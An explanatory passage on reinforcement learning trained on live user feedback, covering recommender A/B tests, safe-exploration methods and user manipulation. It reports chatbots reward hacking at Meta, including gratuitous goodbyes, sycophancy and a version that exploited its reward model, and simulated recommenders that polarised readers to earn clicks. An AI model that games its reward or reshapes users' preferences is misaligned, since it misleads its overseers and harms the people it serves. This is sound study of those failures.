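One of the earliest large trials ran from August 2002 to April 2004 at Mitos, an Israeli online bookshop. When a shopper put a book in the basket, the site suggested three more from a catalogue of over 15,000 items. The baseline system predicted a shopper's next purchase from the last few. The new system also estimated how much a recommendation raised the chance of each purchase and what shoppers tended to buy afterwards. It then calculated the policy with the highest long-run profit, so there was little to gain from recommending a book that the shopper would probably buy anyway.

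The shop assigned shoppers to the two systems at random and compared the profit per visit, leaving out the first book because shoppers had mostly chosen it without help. Profit was 28% higher with the new system, which had been running for almost a year by then. When the researchers shuffled the profits between the groups at random, 8% of the shuffles produced a difference at least that large, so luck remains a possible explanation. When they simulated shoppers with the model they had learned from the site's data, the long-run policy earned only about 1% more than recommending the likeliest purchases. Leaving out the first book inflates the live percentage, but not nearly enough to explain the difference between the two results. Either the simulation missed something important about shoppers or the true gain was well below 28%.

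The 12.5% rise in clicks for Yahoo's news bandit, by contrast, came from replaying logs of randomly chosen articles. Li and colleagues used about 36 million visits from one week in May 2009. The replay goes through the visits in order and keeps only those where the bandit picks the article the visitor saw. The bandit learns from the recorded responses to these visits, which also count towards its score. With 20 articles to choose from, the replay would use about one visit in 20.

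The baseline learned each article's average click rate and occasionally showed a random article. Giving it information about visitors raised its clicks by 10.8%, so most of LinUCB's gain came from personalisation and little from its more careful exploration. Those figures are for traffic where the system always shows the article it rates highest. On the traffic reserved for exploration, LinUCB got 24.2% more clicks than the baseline, while the simple personalised learner got 1.2% fewer.

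A replay gives the right answer on average only if visits are independent. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), which studies the same page, assumes this is approximately true. A live test would also have included readers who come back the next day tired of a topic.

### YouTube's small gains and one loss

YouTube tested its policy-gradient recommender on live users, and Rawat summarises the results. The policy was one of several systems that selected candidate videos. A separate model then ranked the candidates and built the page, so even a large change in the policy could have only a modest effect on what people saw. The engineers tested the policy's parts one at a time.

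| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Train on data that includes 5% exploratory traffic | +0.07% | – |
| Add importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Allow for recommending 16 videos at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Go back from 16 videos to one | −0.66% | – |
| Raise the cap on importance weights from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | – |

The baseline in each row is the version in use at the time, so the gains can't be added together. None of the rows compares the policy with a system without reinforcement learning.

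In the last row, users watched less with a higher cap. In theory, raising the cap should reduce the bias in training, but it also lets a single logged choice count as much as 148 ordinary ones. The most likely reason for the drop is that a few lucky choices in the log dominated what the policy learned.

The third row shows that people watched slightly fewer videos but spent about 1% longer on each. They may have found the videos more absorbing, or the policy may just have picked longer ones.

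Adding the importance weights nearly tripled the nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks, so the policy changed which videos YouTube considered showing. It is unclear whether planning ahead helped, because the engineers published no test of different discount factors. Matveev and colleagues raise the same doubt about Kuaishou's OneRec. A live gain for OneRec would therefore show that its recommendations had improved, but not that long-term reward was the reason.

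### Later tests of recommenders

Facebook ran an A/B test comparing its Q-learning system for notifications with the ordinary prediction model it replaced. According to Rawat, the test showed no difference at first, when the new policy had learned only from the old system's logs. Results improved as the policy retrained every day on the responses to its own decisions. If the engineers had stopped the test after the first few days, they might have concluded that the method didn't work.

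In January 2021, the Chinese shopping site Taobao ran a one-week test of a reinforcement learning system that helps rank newly listed products by their expected value over time. New products received 8.67% more page views and 18.03% more sales than when ranked by predicted clicks. These figures cover only new products, and some of the extra sales may have replaced sales of older products on the same pages.

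*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system at Kuaishou that optimises the relationship between each viewer and each video creator. Its state consists of features of the viewer, the creator, their past interactions and the time since the last one. Its action is a number that raises or lowers the creator's videos in the ranking. Separate critics estimate the future value of four responses: a click, a proper view, a follow and a gift to the creator. Gifts occur in only about 0.01% of samples, so the network learns about them partly from the more common responses.

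A viewer may not meet the same creator again for weeks, and the company can't store every pair's full history. It could match an interaction with the pair's previous one only 47% of the time. The team therefore trained a network to predict the state at the pair's next meeting, and trained the policy on those predictions. So the policy learns partly from simulated data, even though it runs on a live service.

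Li and colleagues at Kuaishou report that, in online A/B tests, their system produced higher user satisfaction and higher platform profits than the methods they compared it with. The reward counts clicks, views, follows and gifts but has no separate term for satisfaction, so any rise in satisfaction is a side effect. Evidence of a rise would be more convincing if it came from asking viewers than from measuring the same kinds of behaviour that the system learned to increase.

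Live gains can also be smaller than simulated ones. When Meta's engineers compared penalty strengths for their advertiser bidding system in a simulator, the system improved by more than 0.5%. Rawat reports gains of 0.17% and 0.16% in two one-week live tests, each covering about 50 billion ad impressions. The setting chosen in the simulator worked live, but the simulated gain was roughly three times the real one.

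### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta give one of the fullest public accounts of training a chatbot on its users' reactions. They first looked for a reaction associated with long-term use. Among new users of the Meta AI chatbot, a rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but enthusiastic people may still be more likely both to give hearts and to stay.

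The team then trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of which had received a heart, about a hundred times the usual share. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

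To test whether the scores predict live behaviour, the researchers took ten earlier versions of the chatbot and scored each one's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions measured in A/B tests. Meta removed the numbers from the published chart, so readers can't check whether the predicted changes were the right size. None of the ten versions had trained on the heart score, so none had learned to exploit its mistakes. The test shows that the reward model can compare chatbots like these, which is easier than staying accurate while a chatbot trains against it.

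For that harder test, the team trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score and 0.3 to a safety score, both from reward models trained on experts' judgements. The versions differed in the weight given to the heart score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned to write more like the best-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

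| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts (live) | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. A million replies receive about 1,000 hearts, so the gains are roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 95% interval is 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger.

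These intervals are too narrow because Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were a separate trial, but Meta randomised users, and one user can give many hearts. If the standard error were 9% larger, the smaller gain would no longer be clearly different from zero. The larger gain would still be clearly different from zero if the standard error were twice the calculated size.

The results for the version that gained 28% don't support the paper's introduction, which describes gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That version's helpfulness score fell by 0.25. By the usual formula for reward models, this means experts would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the version with a weight of 0.1. Safety violations rose by 11–12% in both versions.

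### Why did the chatbot keep saying goodbye?

People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with a weight of 0.3 learned to say goodbye for no reason. When a user repeatedly typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day after every line. This is reward hacking, because the farewells raise the predicted number of hearts without helping anyone.

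Han and colleagues saw clear reward hacking only in that version, but the milder one also showed some. It said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. In one published example, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting.

The goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase. They account for an extra 2% or so of replies, and if each is twice as likely as average to get a heart, they raise total hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people probably value warmth most.

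Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because the team counted hearts per message, not per user or per conversation. If people tend to give one heart at the end of a chat, cutting chats from ten messages to eight raises hearts per message by 25%, even if nobody is happier. The fall in follow-up questions makes this a real possibility.

The researchers chose hearts because they correlate with continued use, but the reported live results cover only hearts and don't show whether people came back. They suggest rewarding a reply that is likely to get a heart only when it also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores together. A chatbot could then say goodbye when the user is leaving, but would get no reward for saying it to someone who has just arrived.

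### Eight releases of Meta's character chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer effort at Meta, whose stated goal is to increase engagement with chatbots that play characters people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team developed 15 versions and released eight of them after the public launch, between August 2024 and April 2025. It tested each release for seven days against the version then in use, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

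The tests' two main measures are breadth and depth of use. Breadth is the average share of the test's periods, presumably days, in which a person used the chatbots at all. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used them at least once. Nie and colleagues don't specify whether that amount is messages, minutes or something else.

Depth can be misleading on its own. If one person sends 20 messages and another sends two, depth is 11. If the second person stops using the chatbots, depth rises to 20 although total use has fallen. Breadth would fall, so a release is more clearly an improvement when both go up.

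Seven of the eight releases improved engagement, though not all of the gains were statistically significant. The largest gain in breadth was 8.8%, from a release that also raised depth by 11.2%. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%, from a different release. A third release raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

Reinforcement learning was not the only thing that changed between releases. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and a release that let the chatbot send pictures unprompted, and included other improvements, added 2.1%. Two experiments tested individual choices within the reinforcement learning. Training on conversations with the latest version instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. GRPO gave 1.5% more breadth than a method that learns from pairs of replies. All the training optimised one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation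 fixed, much like a bandit algorithm.

The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. The team measured progress during development by how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's. In successful releases, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65%.

Version 12 was the exception. Its win rate reached 70.7% on conversations with the public, but breadth rose only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations with staff and contractors, its win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored too highly. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%. The three later releases followed this rule and engagement rose again, but the threshold is based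 on one failure, so it is a rough guide at best.

Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions, but this can't fully explain its result, because version 11 had a similar surge and was one of the most successful releases. In a separate experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, and the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. Correcting the reward wasn't enough to stop the increase because the chatbot was copying its own earlier messages in the conversation.

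### Which user signals proved unreliable?

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply: continue within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. They decided against using any of these predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- **Late approval.** People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and save it for the final answer. The model therefore prefers long answers to questions.
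- **Approval at the end.** People often react as they leave, when flattery and good wishes are common, so the model learns to favour those. This can encourage sycophancy, which a later section examines.
- **Different habits.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and making images. A model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
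- **Earlier mood.** A user who was already happy is likely to approve of the next reply, whatever its quality.

The team kept two of the predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used them only to help choose replies for the training data. The chatbot is never trained directly to maximise these predictions, which limits how far it can exploit their errors.

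Han and colleagues used hearts as a direct reward and got more hearts. Both Meta teams ran into the same problem, since people give approval as they leave, and this taught the earlier chatbot to say goodbye. To address this, Han and colleagues kept the weight on hearts low, while Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators. Version 12 shows that a chatbot can also exploit a reward model trained on annotators' choices.

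### What A/B tests leave out

Most of these tests were short. Meta tested each release of its character chatbots for seven days, Taobao's test lasted a week, and one of YouTube's published charts covers five days. Han and colleagues don't give the length of their test. The effect at Kuaishou took about 100 days to level off, so a one-week test would have captured only part of it. Short tests can also overstate a benefit, because users may enjoy it when a chatbot starts sending pictures or cheerful good wishes but find it tiresome after two months.

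The measured outcome is nearly always something the company wants more of, such as watch time, sales, hearts or days of use. These are easy to count, and they do indicate something about what people like. But a person who spends longer with a companion chatbot may be enjoying it or may be neglecting friends, and breadth and depth would rise either way. These measures also miss losses elsewhere. The last version of the character chatbot before the public launch solved 50.5% of problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from. That probably matters little in role-play, but a user who asks the character for help with homework would get worse answers.

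Companies also withhold the figures needed to interpret their percentages. The bookshop did not disclose its profits. Meta did not publish the absolute level of engagement with its characters, so outsiders can't tell how much extra use a 19.4% rise in engagement depth represents.

Reports of failures are even harder to find. Rawat says that field applications are rare and few have adequate documentation. Nie and colleagues are unusual in describing a release that went wrong, but they could present it as part of a project that succeeded overall. A company whose only reinforcement learning project failed has much less reason to write it up. In the marketing experiments that Hut and Masoero studied, the new version did better only 57% of the time. This suggests that a published record made up almost entirely of gains is incomplete, although marketing campaigns are not recommenders.

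Selecting the best result within a study also inflates it. Suppose eight releases each truly raise engagement by 4%, and each test has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The best of the eight will typically show a gain of about 7%. An "up to" figure such as 8.8% or 19.4% is therefore likely to be somewhat too high, even if every test was sound.

Finally, an A/B test assumes that what one group receives doesn't affect the other. An advertising system at Alibaba shows how this assumption can fail. In a live test with ten advertisers who bid on separate keywords, a learned bidding policy raised purchases per unit of cost by 35%. With 1,000 advertisers competing against one another, the same policy raised them by only 6%, because each learner drove up the others' prices. Adding a shared reward for the total purchases of all advertisers increased the gain to 13%.

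Creators on a video platform compete for viewers' attention. If a new policy recommends lesser-known creators to 10% of viewers, those creators may hardly notice. If it recommends them to everyone, some will earn enough to post more, while established creators may post less or leave, and the videos available to all viewers will change. A test on 10% of viewers can't measure that change. The test groups can also affect each other through shared training data. At the bookshop, both systems updated their models with purchases from both groups, so the baseline learned partly from shoppers who had seen the other system's recommendations.

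## How can a system learn by trial and error on people without harming them?

A system that learns from live users has to make some choices before anyone knows their effects. Suppose a video app shows random clips to a few viewers to learn what people like, and a clip promoting extreme diets reaches someone recovering from an eating disorder. Or suppose a bank's chatbot tries several replies to customers who can't make a payment, and one reply offers them another loan. The system may learn to avoid a choice that turns out badly, but only after that choice has hurt somebody. The next section covers the harm that a badly chosen reward can do.

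A learner shared across users also tends to make more mistakes with unusual ones, because it has the least data about them. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, adds that such errors can sustain themselves. If a system gives a group less help, it records less benefit in that group, which seems to justify giving the group less again.

Updates can also cause harm, because a retrained version can be worse than the one it replaces. As den Hengst points out, ordinary reinforcement learning has no built-in way to respect safety limits, so designers have to add one.

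### Forbidding actions by rule

The simplest safeguard is a list of forbidden actions. Before each choice, the system checks the user's situation, removes the actions the rules forbid, and lets the learner choose from the rest. For example, a bank's chatbot with a rule against offering loans to customers who have missed a payment couldn't try such an offer even once.

A large penalty in the reward is a weaker substitute. Suppose a risky reply earns 0.6 more reward than a safe one but does serious harm once in 200 conversations, and the penalty for harm is 100. The penalty lowers the average reward by only 0.5 per conversation, so the learner will keep giving the risky reply. Zhao warns that optimisation can give up a medical exclusion for more reward in this way.

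Safety rules work only if designers know in advance which actions are dangerous and when, and the system can recognise those situations. For example, a rule that stops a bank's chatbot from suggesting borrowing to customers who have missed a payment fails if the bank's records don't yet show the missed payment. It can also fail if the chatbot's filter doesn't recognise the wording of the suggestion. According to den Hengst, even rules that work can limit exploration and slow learning, and very strict ones may make an acceptable policy impossible to find by trial and error.

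### Limiting expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm. The learner then has to solve this problem:

maximise E[total reward] while E[total cost] ≤ limit

A common method puts a price on harm and adjusts it:

1. Train the policy on the reward minus the price times the cost.
2. Measure how much harm the policy does.
3. Raise the price if the harm is above the limit, and lower it if the harm is below.
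4. Repeat until the harm settles at or below the limit.

Suppose the bank's chatbot can answer debt questions itself, which solves 80% of problems but results in harmful advice in 2% of conversations. It can also pass customers to staff, which solves 60% and harms nobody. If harmful advice is allowed in at most 0.5% of conversations, the best policy is to answer a quarter of the questions itself and pass the rest to staff, which solves 65% of problems.

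The two options are equally good when the penalty for one harmful conversation equals the value of 10 solved problems. If the penalty starts at zero, the chatbot first learns to answer every question itself, and it gives harmful advice at four times the permitted rate until the penalty reaches 10. This happens because the limit applies to the final policy, not to the learning process. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) draws this distinction.

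Designers can avoid this by training in a simulator or on logs first, but then the limit is only as reliable as the simulator or the estimates from the logs. They also need a way to measure harm, because unrecorded harm doesn't count towards the limit. A policy exactly at the limit still gives harmful advice in 5,000 of every million conversations. Zhao argues that a limit on average harm may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that medical systems may also need forbidden actions and clinicians with the authority to overrule the system.

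### Staying close to the old system's results

A company with a working system can require the learner to do nearly as well throughout the learning process. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, add this requirement to a bandit similar to LinUCB. At every step, the learner's expected total reward has to be at least (1 − α) times the old system's, where α is the loss the company will accept. For each visit, the algorithm does the following:

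1. It finds the action that an ordinary bandit would try.
2. It adds up a guaranteed total, counting the old system's average reward for visits where it copied that system and the lowest plausible reward for visits where it explored, including this one.
3. It tries the action if the guaranteed total is high enough, and otherwise does what the old system would do.

Suppose the old system gets 100 clicks from 1,000 visits, and the company accepts a 5% loss. The learner's guaranteed total must be at least 95 clicks after 1,000 visits, and proportionally less before that. The learner has no data on a new article, so the article's lowest plausible reward is 0. By the 20th visit, the old system would have averaged 2 clicks, so the learner needs 1.9. Copying the old system on the first 19 visits guarantees exactly 1.9, so the learner can show the new article on the 20th. At this rate it can explore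 on 50 of the 1,000 visits, because the other 950 guarantee 95 clicks.

Each exploratory choice risks losing fewer clicks as the learner gathers data. When the lower confidence bound on the article's click rate reaches 6 per 100 visits, the learner can show the article on 125 of the 1,000 visits. When the bound reaches 9.5, the learner can show it on every visit.

Kazerouni and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 100 possible actions, where the old system always chose the tenth-best action. Their algorithm never broke the requirement in the first 1,000 rounds, while the ordinary bandit broke it often, especially when the permitted loss was small. Their algorithm learned more slowly at first, but the total reward it lost by being cautious stopped growing after a while.

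The basic method requires the company to know the old system's average reward, but a second version estimates it as it runs. Both versions assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features and that its noise stays within known bounds. If those assumptions are wrong, the "lowest plausible" reward may be too high and the guarantee fails.

The guarantee also covers expected clicks, not actual ones. The old system's total would typically vary by nine or ten clicks from one set of 1,000 visits to the next. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that no learner can be guaranteed never to perform worse than the old system. The paper adds that switching back may not repair the damage when actions have later effects. For example, switching back won't help a reader who has already deleted the app after three bad recommendations.

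A guarantee about the total also doesn't protect each group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 visits come from speakers of a minority language, who provide 5 of the old system's 100 clicks. The learner could lose all five and still reach 95. A separate requirement for that group would prevent this, but it would allow only two exploratory visits out of 50 at first, so the system would learn very slowly what these people like. And a requirement about clicks would not stop the system from showing the extreme-diet clip if people click on it.

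### Updating only when the logs support it

Companies can also keep a new policy away from users until logged data support it. They train the policy on one part of the log and estimate its reward on the other part using importance weights. They then calculate a lower confidence bound for that reward and release the policy only if the bound is higher than the old system's result.

Suppose the old system earns 10 clicks per 100 visits and the new one is estimated to earn 12, with a margin of error of 3. The low estimate is 9, so the company keeps the old system. With four times as much data, the margin would shrink to 1.5. If the estimate stayed at 12, the low estimate would rise to 10.5 and the company would release the new system.

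This check requires the probabilities with which the old system chose its actions, and a log that covers the actions the new policy would take. Hidden confounding, where an unrecorded factor affects both the old system's choices and the outcomes, can invalidate the result. The check also becomes less reliable as more policies are tested. If a company tests 20 policies that are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, one will pass on average.

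Gupta's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, defines a ranking policy as unsafe if it does worse than the system in production. To reduce this risk during training, the method maximises the estimated reward minus a penalty, which grows as the new ranking distributes users' attention differently from the old one and shrinks as data accumulate. If a low-ranked item has received a single click, ordinary weighting may move it straight to the top, while the safe method moves it up only slightly.

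Gupta tested the method on three public search datasets with simulated clicks. The scores below measure ranking quality, where 1 is the best. The last two columns show roughly how many logged interactions each method needed to match the old ranker.

| Dataset | Old ranker | Standard method, 400 interactions | Safe method, 400 interactions | Standard method needs | Safe method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
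| Yahoo | 0.677 | 0.659 | 0.677 | 1,100 | 125 |
| MSLR-WEB30k | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 10,000 | 350 |
| Istella | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.635 | 11,000 | 400 |

With plenty of data, the two methods performed equally well. But the safe method did worse than the old ranker at the very beginning. Gupta attributes this to having to estimate the old ranker's behaviour from the log.

The guarantee assumes that clicks depend in a known way on an item's relevance and position. To avoid relying on this, Gupta proposes a second method that removes the reward for moving an item too far from its old position. With a limit of 15%, the system gains almost nothing by moving an item from eighth place to above sixth. Gupta proves that a tight enough limit can keep any loss as small as the designer wants, however users click, though it also restricts gains. In the experiments, the limit loosened as data accumulated.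 It disappears in the long run, which leaves users unprotected if the clicks are still misleading.

### Different limits for different requests

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa have a component that decides which of thousands of "skills", or small apps, should handle a request. *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (2022) describes training this component on logs, with a reward that combines users' feedback with the predictions of other models. If a retrained version overestimates how well a skill will handle a request, requests that used to work may fail.

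*Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee and Lee, 2022) limits how much each update can change the system's policy for sending requests to skills. It measures the overlap between the old and new policies' probabilities. If the old policy sends a request to one skill 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, and the new policy changes this to 80% and 20%, the overlap is 90%. One of the paper's three sets of limits requires an overlap of at least 99% for shopping, home automation and notifications, but lets music range from 90% to 97%.

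During training, the algorithm applies a penalty whenever the overlap leaves its range, and adjusts the size of the penalty for each type of request. Rare types count as much as common ones, so good results on music can't hide a problem in a small category. In tests on about 40 million logged samples, this method balanced earning reward and staying within the limits better than the alternatives did.

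Designers have to know which types of request are critical, and the assistant has to classify each request correctly. The penalties make the policy more likely to stay within the limits but don't guarantee it. More importantly, the limits measure change, not harm. An update could leave 99% of shopping behaviour unchanged and still break the requests that matter most. The upper limit for music even requires some change, even if the old choices were better.

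### Safeguards in a live health trial

Oralytics, the toothbrushing study, used practical safeguards with real participants. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with 10 people, followed by a main trial in which 70 people took part for 70 days each. Twice a day, a Thompson sampling bandit decided whether to send each participant a message encouraging them to brush. Too many messages could annoy participants into ignoring them or dropping out, and too few would leave them without support, so the reward took account of both brushing quality and the likely burden of the messages.

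The team prepared for technical failures. Each time the system made a decision, it produced a 70-day schedule, so participants would still get messages if it later stopped working. Beyond the first two weeks of each schedule, the chance of sending a message at each decision point was fixed at 50%. If the algorithm failed to choose, the whole schedule used that 50% chance, which gave about one message a day. The system stored damaged or late data but did not learn from them. Staff checked daily how many messages each participant had received and contacted the engineers if the number was too high or too low.

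Changing the algorithm during a registered trial can invalidate the results, so the team had to plan these safeguards in advance. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* recommends first testing candidate algorithms on several kinds of simulated users, including some who tire of the messages. It also recommends reporting results for the worst-off quarter of users as well as the average, and keeping the probability of each action away from 0 and 1. Limiting the probabilities this way makes the data more useful afterwards but means some people get messages the algorithm predicts will be unhelpful. The Oralytics team later used the trial's data to re-evaluate its design decisions, according to *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024).

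The trial shows that a research team can run these safeguards with live users, but not how much harm they prevented, because no participants went without them. Eighty people are also too few to rule out rare problems. A harm that affects one person in 100 would have about a 45% chance of not appearing in a group that size.

The methods with formal guarantees or limits have less evidence from live use. Kazerouni and colleagues tested theirs in simulations, Kachuee and Lee on logs, and Gupta on simulated clicks, leaving A/B tests for future work.

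### Staged release and Reward Reports

For medical systems, Zhao recommends starting with logs and simulations, then testing on data from elsewhere. The next step is a silent trial, in which the system makes recommendations that nobody acts on. If these steps go well, developers can let the system advise staff in a limited way and then run a controlled trial. A silent trial can reveal a dangerous recommendation before it reaches a patient, but it can't show how patients would respond to a new recommendation.

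After release, developers should monitor the system's actions, its results for different groups and how often staff overrule it. If any of these changes markedly, they should review the system or return to the earlier version. Small groups need particular care because their estimates are noisy, so finding no difference between groups is not evidence that they fare equally well.

Monitoring is easier if the designers have written down what they expected. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) propose a document that developers keep updating while the system is in use. It records what the system optimises, why the designers chose that goal, what they assumed, and what evidence would prove them wrong. A model card, which is more common, describes a model at one point in time and would miss changes that come from retraining or from how people use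 the system.

The bank's report might record that the chatbot counts a problem as solved if the customer doesn't get in touch again within a week. It would state that this assumes silence means satisfaction, and that a rise in formal complaints would be evidence against that assumption. Gilbert and colleagues provide sample reports for systems including Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot and the MovieLens film recommender. The samples show what a team could write down, but not whether teams that keep such reports notice harm sooner.

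## Can a system trained on user feedback learn to exploit its users?

A system can do exactly what its reward encourages and still harm people, because its actions can change how they respond. Some actions change what a user wants (induced preference change). Others change only the feedback, as when a chatbot hides a mistake and gets a thumbs-up. A policy may get more reward from either kind of action than from serving the user.

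Suppose a news app earns a reward of 1 for each click. Readers with broad tastes click on 50% of varied articles and 30% of angry political ones. Each angry article has a 20% chance of permanently turning a broad reader into a narrow one, who clicks on 80% of angry articles. With a discount of 0.9, the long-run values are:

- **Showing a broad reader only varied articles:** 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5
- **Showing a narrow reader only angry articles:** 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8
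- **Showing a broad reader only angry articles:** V = 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × V), so V is about 6.2

A sequential learner therefore shows broad readers angry articles, even though these readers click on them less at first. A bandit shows them varied articles because the initial click rate is higher (0.5 versus 0.3). A sequential learner with a discount below about 0.77 does the same.

The reward doesn't measure whether readers would have welcomed the change. The calculation would be the same if the app had introduced them to a hobby they came to love, so a profitable change in taste isn't necessarily harmful.

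### User tampering in a simulated news feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) formally define the problem in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. The definition also covers welcome changes, such as a new hobby.

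Kasirzadeh and Evans then looked for tampering in a simulation. Each session has 30 political articles, and for each one the recommender chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. When partisan users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made social media users more polarised.

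Q-learning found a policy with three stages. For left-leaning users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, and their responses revealed their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked on. It did the reverse with right-leaning users, and followed the same pattern with users who had not been part of its training. Centrists mostly got centrist articles, because the recommender had no way to polarise them.

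The tactic earned about as much reward as a simple policy that recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, since repeated training still led to the harmful policy. But the similar rewards also suggest that a company in this situation could forbid the tactic without losing much.

They suggest a system in which the part that predicts users' engagement doesn't plan ahead, while other parts plan ahead for the interests of creators or society. They don't propose a penalty, and they did not test this design.

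### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that developers estimate how a recommender would change users' tastes before they release it. Developers would train a model on past sessions to predict users' choices and how their tastes develop, then use it to simulate how users would respond to the new recommender. They would compare the resulting tastes with those users started with and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

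The comparison can also serve as a penalty during training. The reward for each item a user chooses is then the sum of its values under their current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have under random recommendations. A policy that overwrites people's tastes scores well on the first value but badly on the other two.

The test used simulated users who drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which makes them more rewarding to serve. The table shows the total value of what users chose over a session.

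| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Sequential | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Sequential, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the sequential recommender produced the most engagement, but users got nothing of value when judged by their original tastes. The one-step recommender moved users less far in the same direction, so ignoring later rewards reduces the problem but does not remove it.

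The penalty kept users' tastes much closer to both reference points. It also reduced the sequential recommender's engagement by 30%, to below that of the one-step recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company might disagree.

These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A company would instead need a model learned from its logs, so the team tested that too. The penalty still raised the sum of the three values from 3.4 to 15.5. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised policy's total at 7.2, more than twice the true figure, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the damage.

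The penalty can also discourage good changes, because it applies even when a recommendation leads someone to a new interest that they would not have found through random recommendations.

### Does this happen outside simulations?

Both simulations show that a learner can discover how to change people when doing so increases its reward. They don't show how often a learner would be rewarded for this on real services, because the researchers built the opportunity into the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a learner would act on its incentive to manipulate.

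They cite experiments in which the content people saw affected their moods, beliefs and preferences. But they wrote in 2022 that the degree of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

A rise in click rates could come from better recommendations or from changes in readers' tastes, so click rates alone can't show whether a system has learned to exploit its users. Researchers could test for changed tastes more directly by randomly assigning people to a one-step or a sequential recommender for several months, then offering both groups the same random selection of items. If the groups chose differently, the recommenders had affected their tastes differently. Researchers would still have to ask people whether they were happy with the change.

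### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

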